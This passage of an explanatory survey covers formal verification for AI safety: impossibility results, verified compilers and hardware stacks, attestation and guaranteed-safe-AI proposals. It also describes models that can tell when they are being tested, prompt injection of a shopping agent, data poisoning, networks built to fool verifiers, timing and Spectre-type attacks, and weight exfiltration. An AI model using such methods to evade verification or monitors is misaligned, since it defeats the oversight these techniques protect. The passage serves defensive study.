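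Larger error rates are easy to test. If 459 randomly chosen inputs all give safe results, one can be 99 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, provided the inputs in real use come from the same distribution. For an error rate of one in a billion, which Yao thinks society will demand of powerful systems, the same confidence would take about 4.6 billion tests.

Yao also claims that safe networks have measure zero, so weights picked at random would have no chance of producing one. The proof assumes that a tiny change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe. That is false for the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), which never exceeds 0.5 on inputs from 0 to 1. If the safety limit is 0.6, this network stays safe even when every number in the formula changes by 1 per cent, because its output remains below 0.55. Yao's simulation also contradicts the claim, since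 0.372 per cent of 50,000 random policies met the safety threshold.

For some transformers, the argument that verification takes too much computation does not depend on P ≠ NP. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study *unique-hard-attention transformers*, a simplified type in which each position in the text attends to exactly one other position, the one with the highest score. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is *EXPSPACE-complete*. If the transformer accepts exactly the texts that break some rule, this amounts to deciding whether any text breaks the rule.

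EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the problem's size. By the space hierarchy theorem, some of these problems cannot be solved with polynomial memory. The proof resembles the halting argument, in that a program with more memory can simulate every program with less and give the opposite answer. An EXPSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any problem in the class, so it needs more than polynomial memory. It also needs more than polynomial time, because the memory a program can fill is limited by the number of steps it takes. These results are proven, but the stronger claim that the problem takes doubly exponential time relies on an unproved assumption.

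This is difficult because a small transformer of this type can count extremely far. It can require a text to consist of numbered blocks, and use attention to compare each block with the one before it and with the last block that had the same number. This lets a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with n reject every text shorter than 2^(2ⁿ) symbols and still accept a longer one. For n = 10 that length is about 10³⁰⁸, so the shortest counterexample could be too long for anyone to write down.

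This also limits what the result means for deployed models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. If a counterexample has to fit within that limit, and the limit is not vastly larger than the model, anyone given the counterexample can check it by running the model. The problem is then in NP, and the argument again depends on P ≠ NP. Bergsträßer and colleagues also identify restricted transformers for which the problem is easier, and they suggest looking for others that cannot count as high.

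| Systems | Deciding whether any input breaks a rule | Is a fast general method impossible? |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary programs | Undecidable | Yes, proved |
| Unique-hard-attention transformers, texts of any length | EXPSPACE-complete | Yes, proved |
| ReLU networks | NP-complete | Only if P ≠ NP |

### What finite behaviour leaves open

Another argument concerns evidence rather than computing power:

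1. A tester sees how a system behaves on a finite number of inputs.
2. For any finite set of inputs, there is an aligned system and a misaligned system that behave identically on all of them.
3. A tester who relies only on behaviour must give these two systems the same verdict.

The tester therefore either certifies a misaligned system or rejects an aligned one. The sorting program that fails only on lists of 4,097 items is a harmless example, but a model that can tell when it is being tested would be more worrying.

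Yao's "Enumeration Paradox" is a related argument about training. People use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for good behaviour, yet Yao argues that they would need to know those rules to put together a comprehensive set of training examples. This claim is too strong, because people can recognise a rude reply, and so provide useful examples, without being able to define rudeness. But Yao is right that examples alone cannot guarantee what a model will do in cases they leave out.

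Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines the arguments from cost and from finite behaviour into a trilemma: no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable. Tractable here means that the verifier runs in polynomial time relative to the size of the system. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, required alignment to depend only on the function a system computes, but then assumed that it depended on the system's internals. It also used evidence that systems agree on training data to support a claim about agreement everywhere. The revised version of May 2026 avoids the contradiction, and its proof has two parts:

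- A verifier that is sound and complete cannot be tractable, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete and verifying arbitrary programs is undecidable.
- A verifier that is sound and tractable cannot be complete, because in polynomial time it can try only a finite number of inputs. Some aligned system and some misaligned one will agree on all of those inputs. A sound verifier has to reject the misaligned system, so it rejects the aligned one too.

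Agarwal illustrates this with a system that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 per cent of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who tries no input in that range cannot tell them apart. Any n tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide, and the threshold might lie in it.

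But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, not just its outputs. In this example, the verifier could read θ and compare it with 0.05. That check is sound and complete and takes one step, so the example is a counterexample to the proof it is meant to illustrate. A limit on running time restricts how many inputs a verifier can try, but the verifier can also learn about the system in other ways. Interval arithmetic, for instance, bounds a network's output on infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

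Agarwal claims that the two parts are independent, so the second would hold even if P = NP. This is also wrong for verifiers that read the weights, because if P = NP, a fast program could decide the properties of ReLU networks that Katz and colleagues studied.

In an experiment intended to confirm the trilemma, Agarwal trained a network with 32 ReLUs to give an output of at least 0.5 throughout a square region. Interval arithmetic certified a box covering 49 per cent of the region but failed on one covering 64 per cent. This is weak evidence for the trilemma, because interval arithmetic gives the loosest bounds of the common methods.

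The argument from finite behaviour still holds for testers who can only send inputs to a system and read its answers, as is the case for most outsiders who test commercial models. For verifiers that can read the weights, the trilemma follows from the computational complexity argument alone, and for ReLU networks it holds only if P ≠ NP.

Even without access to a system's internals, a few observations can be enough to verify its alignment if something is already known about its structure, just as two points determine a curve known to be a straight line. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) proves a result of this kind for robots. It assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always chooses what scores highest under its own reward function, and that the robot's and the human's rewards are both weighted sums of the same features.

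Suppose that the features are parcels delivered and vases broken, and that the human gives them weights of 1 and −5. There are three routes:

| Route | Parcels delivered | Vases broken | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The human wants route A. A robot with weights v and w prefers A to C if 3v > 0, and A to B if 3v > 5v + w, which simplifies to w < −2v. The test consists only of checking these two inequalities. A robot with weights 1 and −3 passes, although its weights differ from the human's. A robot with weights 1 and −1 fails because it would take route B.

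In general, the method collects such inequalities and checks whether the robot's weights satisfy all of them. The tester can ask for the weights themselves, the rewards of particular states, the robot's estimates of long-term value, or its preferences between courses of action. The method relies on demanding assumptions, including that the features cover everything the robot values. If the robot also valued its battery charge, which is not one of the features, it could pass the test and still take route C to save power. Language models do not come with a known list of features and weights, so the result does not apply to them directly.

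### Designing systems for verification

The best reply to the arguments that verification is undecidable or takes too many resources is that they concern a verifier that must handle every system. Engineers only need one that can handle the system they want to deploy. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, because this is a non-trivial semantic property and therefore falls under Rice's theorem. AI agents nevertheless proved that their Lean version of zlib has this property, writing the code and the proof together.

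Yao defends worst-case analysis on the grounds that a capable system with bad goals would search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to demand proofs that cover every *input*, but the complexity results are about the worst case over *systems*. They show that some networks are hard to verify, which doesn't imply that any particular network is. Current tools handle the ACAS Xu networks easily, for example.

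Melo and colleagues draw the same conclusion from Rice's theorem. They propose building AI systems from components already proved aligned, using only operations that preserve alignment, and guaranteeing that every system halts. If a model always halts and reads L bits of input, one could in principle check all 2^L inputs. It takes less computation to add a filter that passes each output to a judge program and replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. The filtered system meets the judge's criteria by construction, which makes the proof easy, though the system may be less useful. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

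*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, points out that an agent running in a loop may never halt, even if each call to its language model does. Checking outputs one at a time also doesn't guarantee that a series of them is acceptable. A judge that approves every payment below £100, for example, will approve fifty payments of £99. A limit on the agent's total number of steps makes it halt. The paper suggests keeping the number of cases to something like 2⁸⁰, but checking that many would take a computer 38 million years at a billion checks per second. Despite the title of the 2025 version, halting makes alignment decidable but does not make any system aligned, as the 2024 version states.

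*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that restricting attention to finite machines that halt does not solve the problem. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds on every possible finite hardware configuration. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the question is decidable for any one configuration, though it may take a great deal of computation, and engineers deploy systems on particular hardware. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also does not rule out individual proofs that cover every finite size, such as a proof that a sorting program works on lists of every length.

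One can also leave the system unchanged and restrict the inputs. Agarwal describes this as giving up completeness over the full input domain, since the certificate covers only a bounded region. The certificate's value depends on how much real use falls inside that region.

Designing a system to be verifiable limits what it can do. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, the part of the Linux operating system that admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe, and so rejects some harmless ones. How many harmless programs are rejected depends on how crude the rules are. In Pérez-Acle's tests on tiny finite machines, one rule rejected any machine that contained an instruction to open a safe, even if the machine would never reach that instruction. The rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the harmless machines with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. Image classifiers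 trained for certification similarly lose accuracy. Nobody has built a general-purpose language model from verified components, so it is not known how much capability such a design would lose.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* accepts that the impossibility results are worst-case and that narrow, well-specified goals may be achievable. It argues that the worst case is still the right standard for anyone who wants a general guarantee. This is a fair objection to promises to verify any given AI system, but not to a guarantee that a particular system has a stated property.

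### Systems that change or interact

A certificate for a fixed system may no longer hold if the system can rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. If the rule sometimes destroys a safety property and meets a few technical conditions, no algorithm can decide in general whether the next version will preserve that property. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "is still safe after the next change".

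The theorem does not support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. Suppose the safety property is "answers every request", and each modification adds 1 to every answer, except that a program which would have answered 0 stops answering. This rule destroys the property for some programs, so the theorem applies. But if the first version always answers 1, the later versions always answer 2, 3, 4 and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, yet a one-line induction proves that every version answers every request. A real system could similarly adopt a change only if it comes with a proof that the property still holds, though it would then miss some safe improvements for which it could not find a proof.

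The paper also argues that supervising an AI with a second AI cannot solve the problem, because the supervisor would have to be equally general and would need a supervisor of its own. This may be true of a supervisor that has to predict everything the first system could do. A supervisor that only checks proofs can be much simpler than the system that finds them. For example, a relatively simple checking program confirmed the 200-terabyte proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem, although it could not have found the proof itself.

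*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned systems may not be aligned as a group. In one experiment it describes, teams of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. The evidence is limited because neither this experiment nor the others the paper cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

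Proving that each agent stays within a limit does not prove that the group does. If ten agents each have a proved spending limit of £1,000, together they can spend £10,000. An owner who wants to spend no more than £1,000 in total needs a specification for the whole group, which a shared counter could enforce. Such a specification is much harder to write when the agents affect each other through prices, people or institutions, because the proof also needs a description of how those respond.

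## Proofs that reach down to the hardware

A shared counter could keep ten agents within a joint budget of £1,000. Suppose it stores the total spent so far in pence and approves a payment only if total + payment ≤ 100,000. It adds each approved payment to the total, so a short proof by induction shows that the total never exceeds £1,000. The proof is correct for whole numbers of any size, but many programs store a total like this in 32 bits, where a sum that reaches 2³² (4,294,967,296) wraps around to 0. If the agents have spent £900 and one requests £42,948,772.96, the sum is exactly 2³² pence, the machine stores it as 0, and the counter approves the payment.

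The same kind of wraparound caused the bug in Lean's runtime, which the proofs about zlib did not cover. To rule out such faults, a proof has to replace idealised numbers with a *hardware-level semantics*, a mathematical definition of the machine's instructions, arithmetic and circuits.

### The layers beneath a program

Several layers lie between the counter's source code and the electricity in a chip, and the budget can fail at any of them.

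| Layer | What it is | How the budget could fail there |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The counter's source code | The code pays first and checks afterwards |
| Programming language | Rules for what each line of code means | Sums wrap around, although the proof assumed unlimited numbers |
| Compiler | A program that translates source code into machine instructions | A faulty optimisation removes the check |
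| Instruction set | The instructions available to software, and what each one does | Two processor cores read the same total, and each approves a payment |
| Circuit description | Text that defines the processor's gates and memory cells | The processor reads the total before it has finished storing the new one |
| Physical chip | Transistors and wires that carry voltages | Radiation flips a bit of the total |

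Some projects verify the compiler. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the semantics of C requires. The original proof is in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI coding agents moved the core of the compiler to Lean in six weeks, completing all 4,908 necessary proofs.

Another approach is to prove a theorem about the compiled bytes, so that nobody has to trust a compiler. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) does this for xv6, a small Unix-like operating system whose 6,657 lines of code compile to 8,725 instructions. The paper's model of the machine starts from the official definition of RISC-V, an open instruction set, and adds shared memory, a disk, serial ports and power failures. It breaks every instruction into smaller steps, such as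 fetching the instruction and looking up an address, and lets eight cores and the devices interleave these steps in any order.

There are too many orders to check one by one, so the proof tracks which core *owns* each piece of memory. In the budget example, a core would have to take a lock before using the total, and would own the total until it released the lock. The proof could then treat the code that runs while the lock is held as if no other core existed. A general theorem shows that conclusions reached this way also hold for every interleaving the machine allows.

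The main theorem describes what a person at the console can see. If the user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of certain error messages. The theorem does not require any output, so a machine that never printed anything would satisfy it, much as the empty list satisfied the weak sorting specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that running xv6 in an emulator easily shows that it responds. Their theorem also does not rule out one running program leaking data to another.

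The pair completed the 1.6 million lines of proof in 102 days with help from Claude Code, although their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V definition. The RISC-V bug shows that a hardware-level semantics is also a specification that people can get wrong.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes verification that runs from an application down to a chip, though it is much weaker at some steps than at others. In five weeks of evenings and weekends, Hickey directed a small group of AI agents that built an application, a compiler and a RISC-V processor, and then submitted the design to a shared manufacturing run. Lean checked the step from the specification to parts of the circuit. For later steps Hickey relied on SAT solvers, programs that search for an input on which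 two circuits differ, because no general tool could import circuit descriptions into Lean. Of the 902 one-bit memory cells in the first design submitted, 288 came from parts that Lean had checked, and the rest came from circuit descriptions that the agents had written directly.

No proof covers the physical chip. A wire can carry any voltage within a range, and engineers design components so that the voltages settle near two extremes, which everyone else can treat as 0 and 1. Proofs about circuits rely on this *digital abstraction*. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who works on verifying whole systems, gives the example of a saboteur who points a hair dryer at the processor and flips critical bits. Software can break the abstraction too. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which the definition of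 an instruction set does not allow for.

### The lightbulb and the garage door

Chlipala and others have built two small systems that show how much of a system a single proof can cover. The first is a lightbulb that people can switch on and off over the internet. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) represented its application, device drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor in Coq as one mathematical object and proved that the whole system works correctly. Drivers, the programs that control devices, are a good target for proof because, according to *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), they account for most of the 1,057 vulnerabilities reported for Linux between 2018 and 2022.

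The lightbulb theorem is about the system's *trace*, the list of everything the processor reads from its devices and everything it sends to them. The code repository, *bedrock2*, sets out the proof in three parts, all of which use an *invariant*, a condition that stays true as the machine runs:

1. The machine satisfies the invariant when it starts.
2. If the machine satisfies the invariant before a step, it also does so after the step.
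3. A machine that satisfies the invariant has an acceptable trace.

By induction, the trace is acceptable however long the machine runs. Roughly, the invariant is that the machine is a finite number of steps away from completing another round of its main loop in a good state. This allows for the fact that the processor may be halfway through a packet, when its memory does not yet match anything in the source program.

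The processor works on several instructions at once, so the team also had to prove that its results match the compiler's definition of RISC-V. In *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*, Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter (2020) explain that they swapped in the verified hardware and software one at a time, and showed that each worked with a conventional version of the other.

The proof does not cover the Ethernet card that receives the commands, the relay that switches the power, or the tools that turn the circuit description into a configuration for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rearrange. If the relay sticks, the bulb stays on, but the theorem is still true because the processor sent the right signal.

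The second system opens and closes the door of a Lego garage. It uses a conventional microcontroller, so its proof stops at machine code, but its software is more demanding because it has to check cryptographic messages. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) proves all of this software correct, from the mathematics of elliptic curves down to machine code, and proves a fixed limit on its memory use. The proof uses several programming languages and verification tools, but the final theorem refers only to machine code, network packets and mathematics. The only one of these tools a user has to trust is Coq's proof checker.

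Only the garage's owner is supposed to be able to open the door, but the specification identifies the owner as whoever has a certain private key. A thief who copies the key from the owner's phone can therefore open the door without violating the specification. The theorem also doesn't show that forging a message without the key is infeasible. That depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, which cryptographers assume but have not proved.

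### Why the specifications in the middle drop out

Each boundary between layers needs a specification. A definition of a popular programming language can fill a book, while the specification of a small application may fit on a page. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, Chlipala argues that verifying more layers leaves fewer specifications that anyone has to trust, even though it requires more specifications overall.

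To see why, consider four statements:

- H: the circuit behaves as the semantics of the circuit description requires.
- I: the processor carries out each instruction as the instruction set requires.
- L: the program runs as the semantics of its programming language requires.
- A: the system does what the application's specification requires.

The processor proof shows that H implies I, the compiler proof that I implies L, and the application proof that L implies A. Together they show that H implies A. Gruetter, in *Techniques for Foundational End-to-End Verification of Systems Stacks* (2025), describes the result as a theorem in which only the topmost and bottommost specifications appear, here A and H. If the instruction set's definition gives the wrong result for subtraction, the processor proof will fail, because the real circuit subtracts correctly. If the definition is too vague about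 subtraction and the compiler proof needs the missing detail, that proof will fail, so a mistake can survive only if it makes no difference to A.

To illustrate the danger of leaving proofs separate, Chlipala describes a program that tries to read element 101 of a 100-element list. The programmer's proof might assume that the read returns a harmless default value. In C, however, the read is *undefined behaviour*, so the compiler may do anything with a program that attempts it.

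Suppose the list contains spending limits for 100 customers. The program receives a customer number n, reads the nth limit, and then rejects the request if n is greater than 100. Under the programmer's assumption, this is safe, because the program reads a harmless 0 for customer 101 and then rejects the request. But the compiler may infer from the read that n is at most 100, since the program's behavior would otherwise be undefined. The check would then never reject a request, so the compiler deletes it to save time. As a result, customer 101's spending limit is whatever value is in the next piece of memory.

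Both proofs can be valid, the application proof for a language in which the read returns 0 and the compiler proof for one in which it is undefined. They cannot be combined, because the application proof depends on a guarantee that the compiler proof does not provide. Anyone who tries to combine them will discover the mismatch and can fix the program by moving the check before the read.

The argument is sound, and recent work on processors illustrates it. *Granite* (2026) proves that a processor both computes correctly and leaks no more information than a contract of about 700 lines allows. Connecting this proof to one about software removes the contract from the trusted base. Much must still be trusted at the two ends of the combined proof, including models of memory and the outside world, a definition of what an attacker can observe, Rocq's proof checker, and the program that writes the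 circuit out in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. "The bottom specification" is therefore usually several documents, and an auditor has to read them all. The proofs must also share one formal system. If someone translates the instruction set by hand from one tool's language into another's, the two versions may differ.

The application's specification cannot drop out, because no layer above it can expose its mistakes. Hickey, whose project covers almost every layer, writes that the match between the specification and what people want "lives in the human alone". In Hickey's method, agents search a prose description of the goal for gaps and contradictions, and a recorded interview then settles the open questions before anyone writes code. Chlipala suggests that the lessons of joined proofs may carry over to AI systems that improve themselves, so that people would not need to understand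 the systems' internal parts. Chlipala accepts, however, that the top-level specification would still be difficult to get right.

### Code injection

Chlipala also argues that nearly any proved specification protects a system against *code injection*, in which attackers get a system to run instructions of their own. In the classic version, an attacker sends more data than the program has reserved space for, and the excess overwrites memory from which the machine later takes its instructions. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

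1. The specification forbids at least one behaviour that some program on this machine could produce. Call this behaviour BAD.
2. Suppose that an attacker could send an input that made the system run any program of the attacker's choice.
3. The attacker could choose a program that produces BAD, and the system would then violate its specification.
4. The proof shows that no input makes the system violate its specification, so the attacker cannot do this.

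One of Chlipala's examples is an internet service that adds positive numbers, with a specification that requires only that its answers be positive. An attacker who could run any program on the service could make it return 0, so a proof that the service meets its specification rules out such an attacker without listing any methods of attack. The proof also rules out harms that the specification does not mention, such as using injected code to send spam, because the same weakness would let an attacker make the service return 0.

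This reasoning is valid if the proof's model of the machine is detailed enough to allow an injection. Some semantics keep programs and data separate, so data can never become instructions, and a proof rules out injection only because the model already does. In Kaashoek and Zeldovich's model, memory starts out as plain bytes with no distinction between code and data, as on a real machine. A hardware-level semantics therefore makes the conclusion much stronger.

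The argument rules out only attackers with complete freedom, and many attackers don't need that much freedom. If someone could swap one positive answer for another, a customer who asked for 2 + 2 might receive 7, and the service would still meet its specification. Requiring the exact sum would solve the problem for the adding service. For a shopping agent, the specification might forbid orders above the user's credit limit. Hidden instructions on a web page could then cause the agent to buy a worse product for £40, which the specification permits.

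A system can even run an attacker's program without violating its specification. The verified xv6 has a sandbox for unverified programs. Its theorem guarantees that the kernel, the core of the operating system, remains safe, but does not restrict what appears on the console between the start of a sandboxed program and the next restart. A malicious program could therefore display a fake password prompt, and the theorem would still hold.

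For AI, the most important limit concerns learned components. Chlipala extends the argument to attackers who tamper with training data, but only where the learned component is an implementation detail that the specification does not mention. Suppose a verified sorting program uses a neural network to guess a good starting order and then corrects any errors. Corrupting the network could make the program slower, but the output would still be correctly sorted. A chatbot's specification would be more likely to mention the network, for instance by requiring the system to return exactly what a given set of weights produces. Poisoning the training data would then change the specification and the behaviour together, and the proof would still succeed.

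Moon and Varshney's proof about an agent framework avoids this difficulty because it assumes nothing about the model, but for the same reason it gives no information about which of the permitted actions the model will choose.

### Timing

Attackers can also exploit effects that the semantics leaves out. An instruction set defines what a program computes but not how long it takes. Suppose a program checks a 16-byte password byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch. One can prove that it accepts only the correct password. However, a guess with the right first byte takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who can measure the difference can find the bytes one at a time. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, whereas guessing without the timing information could take up to 256¹⁶, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

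The Spectre and Meltdown attacks became public in 2018. *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (Lau, 2026) recounts that this class of attack affected nearly every high-performance processor sold since the mid-1990s. These processors guess what a program will do next and execute it in advance. If the guess is wrong, they undo the changes to registers and memory but leave traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can make the processor read a secret during a wrong guess and then infer it from which later reads are fast. Instruction sets guarantee nothing about caches, so a proof whose bottom specification was an instruction set would not have ruled out these attacks.

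Researchers can include timing in the specification. One of Lau's examples is a multiplier that finishes early if an input is zero. The hardware's contract can state that the multiplier's timing depends only on whether an input is zero. A proof about the software can then show that this timing reveals no secret, for instance because the program never multiplies secret numbers. Together, the hardware and software proofs limit what anyone can learn by observing the system at each clock cycle.

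*Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) traces timing leaks to the source code, the compiler, the processor and interactions between them, so it makes sense to verify the whole system in this case. Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues apply a similar method to hardware security modules, devices that keep cryptographic keys, and prove that these leak nothing beyond what their specification allows. Their proofs model digital circuits cycle by cycle, so they don't cover an attacker who measures power consumption.

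### Networks verified over real numbers

Many proofs about neural networks have the same weakness as the proof about the budget counter, because they treat weights and activations as real numbers. Computers use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed how to exploit the difference systematically. They found inputs for which a complete verifier had wrongly certified a network as robust, and designed other networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

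Verifiers can guard against their own rounding errors by rounding each upper bound up and each lower bound down. The final range is then certain to contain the exact answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this *theoretical soundness*. They point out that users need *practical soundness*, which requires the range to contain whatever the deployed machine calculates, including its rounding errors.

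A sum of three numbers shows how the two can come apart. A standard 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, so it can represent 16,777,216 (which is 2²⁴) but not 16,777,217. Let s be the sum of 1, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216:

- If the machine adds the two large numbers first, they cancel, and s = 1, which is correct.
- If it adds 1 to 16,777,216 first, the result rounds back to 16,777,216, and s = 0.

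The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5 for x between 0 and 1. Adding the term 1 − s to y changes nothing in exact arithmetic, where the term is always 0. A verifier that cancels the large numbers first will prove that y is at most 0.6, which is true of the exact network. But on a machine that adds the numbers in the other order, the term is 1 and y can reach 1.5.

Szász and colleagues built adversarial networks that detect features of the machine they are running on, such as the order and precision of its additions, and use them to mislead verifiers. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They also proved that interval analysis and its variants are not practically sound, and they argue that practical soundness takes much more computation. One difficulty is that ten numbers can be added two at a time in 34,459,425 different orders, and a graphics processor may use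 a different one on each run.

These networks were designed to defeat verification, so the experiment does not show that rounding often invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. The greater risk is a dishonest supplier, who could provide a network that passes verification and misbehaves only on the customer's hardware. An engineer could prevent this by fixing the order and precision of every operation and proving the property for that exact calculation. The proof would then apply only to machines that calculate in the same way, and fixing the operations could make the network slower.

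### Attestation

Even a proof that covers the right arithmetic is of little use to outsiders unless they know which program a machine is running. *Remote attestation* can provide evidence of this. An outsider sends the machine a random number. A protected part of the machine calculates a *hash* (a short fingerprint) of the program in memory, combines it with the number, and authenticates the result with a secret key stored in the hardware. The outsider checks the reply against the hash of the expected program. Because the number is new each time, the machine cannot reuse an old reply.

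Engineers can verify the attestation mechanism itself. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) divides the goal into small properties, one for each hardware module, and checks each one with a program that explores every state the module can reach. A theorem prover then shows that these properties, along with those of the verified software, make the whole mechanism secure.

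In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed building "hardware-enabled guarantees" into AI chips. A developer could use them to attest to a regulator which code and weights had run, for example to prove that the model in use is the one outside evaluators tested. If somebody had also proved a property of that code, attestation would show that the proof applied to what the machine had run. It would not show that the code or weights were any good, because it identifies them by a hash, which can be computed for any model, including one that deceives its users.

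The evidence also depends on keethe attestation key secret, because an attacker who has it can produce a valid report for a program that never ran. Lau gives the example of Intel's SGX, which was meant to protect programs even from the operating system of the computer they run on. Its designers excluded Spectre-type timing attacks from the threats they considered, and an attack called Foreshadow later extracted its core cryptographic keys.

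### Physical limits

Hardware can also limit what a system can do, whatever software it runs. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes physical bounds on the speed, force and reach of robots, and compares them to a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high, regardless of any argument for leaving it on. The proposal is a conceptual framework so far, but the basic idea is familiar from industrial machinery. If a robot arm's moving parts have a mass of 5 kilograms and its motor cannot move them faster than 0.25 metres per second, they carry at most about 0.16 joules of kinetic energy. At 2 metres per second they would carry 10 joules.

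Such a limit needs no assumptions about the robot's program, its training or its goals. An engineer has to trust only the motor and the mechanics, and can test both. But the limit applies equally to actions people want and actions they do not, so a slow, weak arm in a pharmacy can still hand a patient the wrong medicine.

For software agents, the nearest equivalent to limiting the speed of a robot arm is probably limiting the speed of their network connection. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte of model weights out of a data centre would take about three months, long enough for somebody to notice. The limit would not prevent an agent from sending a 300-byte message that instructs a bank to transfer money, which would take less than three milliseconds.

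## Proofs that depend on a model of the world

Whether a message to a bank causes harm depends on how the bank responds. A proof about an agent's software and hardware can limit which messages the agent sends, but it does not cover the bank's response. Proving something about consequences also requires a *world model*, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings.

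In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed basing AI safety on proofs of this kind. The 17 researchers, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that testing cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. For instance, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers hope AI will become safer in the way bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

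### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has four mathematical ingredients:

- The *policy* π is the AI's way of choosing an action, given everything it has observed and done so far.
- The *world model* m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next.
- The *specification* ψ gives each combination of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1.
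- The *verifier* calculates or bounds that value.

If ψ is the probability that the AI breaks a safety rule, the guarantee has the form

P(violation | π, m) ≤ δ

where δ is the risk that society has agreed to accept. If the model allows several distributions, the inequality must hold for the worst of them. A conventional proof that a violation never happens is the case δ = 0.

The verifier checks the AI's outputs before they take effect and lets through only those it can show to be safe under the model. The AI itself can remain a black box. While the system runs, a monitor compares sensor readings with what the model allows and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two disagree. An approval can also expire after a set time, so the verifier never has to predict far ahead.

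Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Component | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
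| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: a pool of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 5: an automated search for failures that also uses the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

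A proof that a program sorts correctly is close to level 5 for world models, because the result does not depend on anything outside the computer. A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A system can mix levels, for instance by combining a rigorous model of its sensors with a much rougher model of the people around it.

The guarantee also has to allow for mistakes in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system acts once a second, this bound is about 92 per cent for a day but only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a year, which is too low to be useful. To get 99 per cent for a year, ε would have to be about one in three billion. The bound is pessimistic because an error in the model often does no harm. But the proof cannot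 establish ε, which has to be estimated from measurement and experience.

### Proof as the only path

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had made a stronger claim about AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks). They called proof the only path to guaranteed control of it. Their argument is roughly this:

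1. However intelligent a system is, it cannot do what is provably impossible.
2. People can model physical, digital and social systems precisely, and so can prove that certain harmful actions are impossible.
3. A system without a proof of safety very probably has weaknesses, and a hostile AGI will find them.

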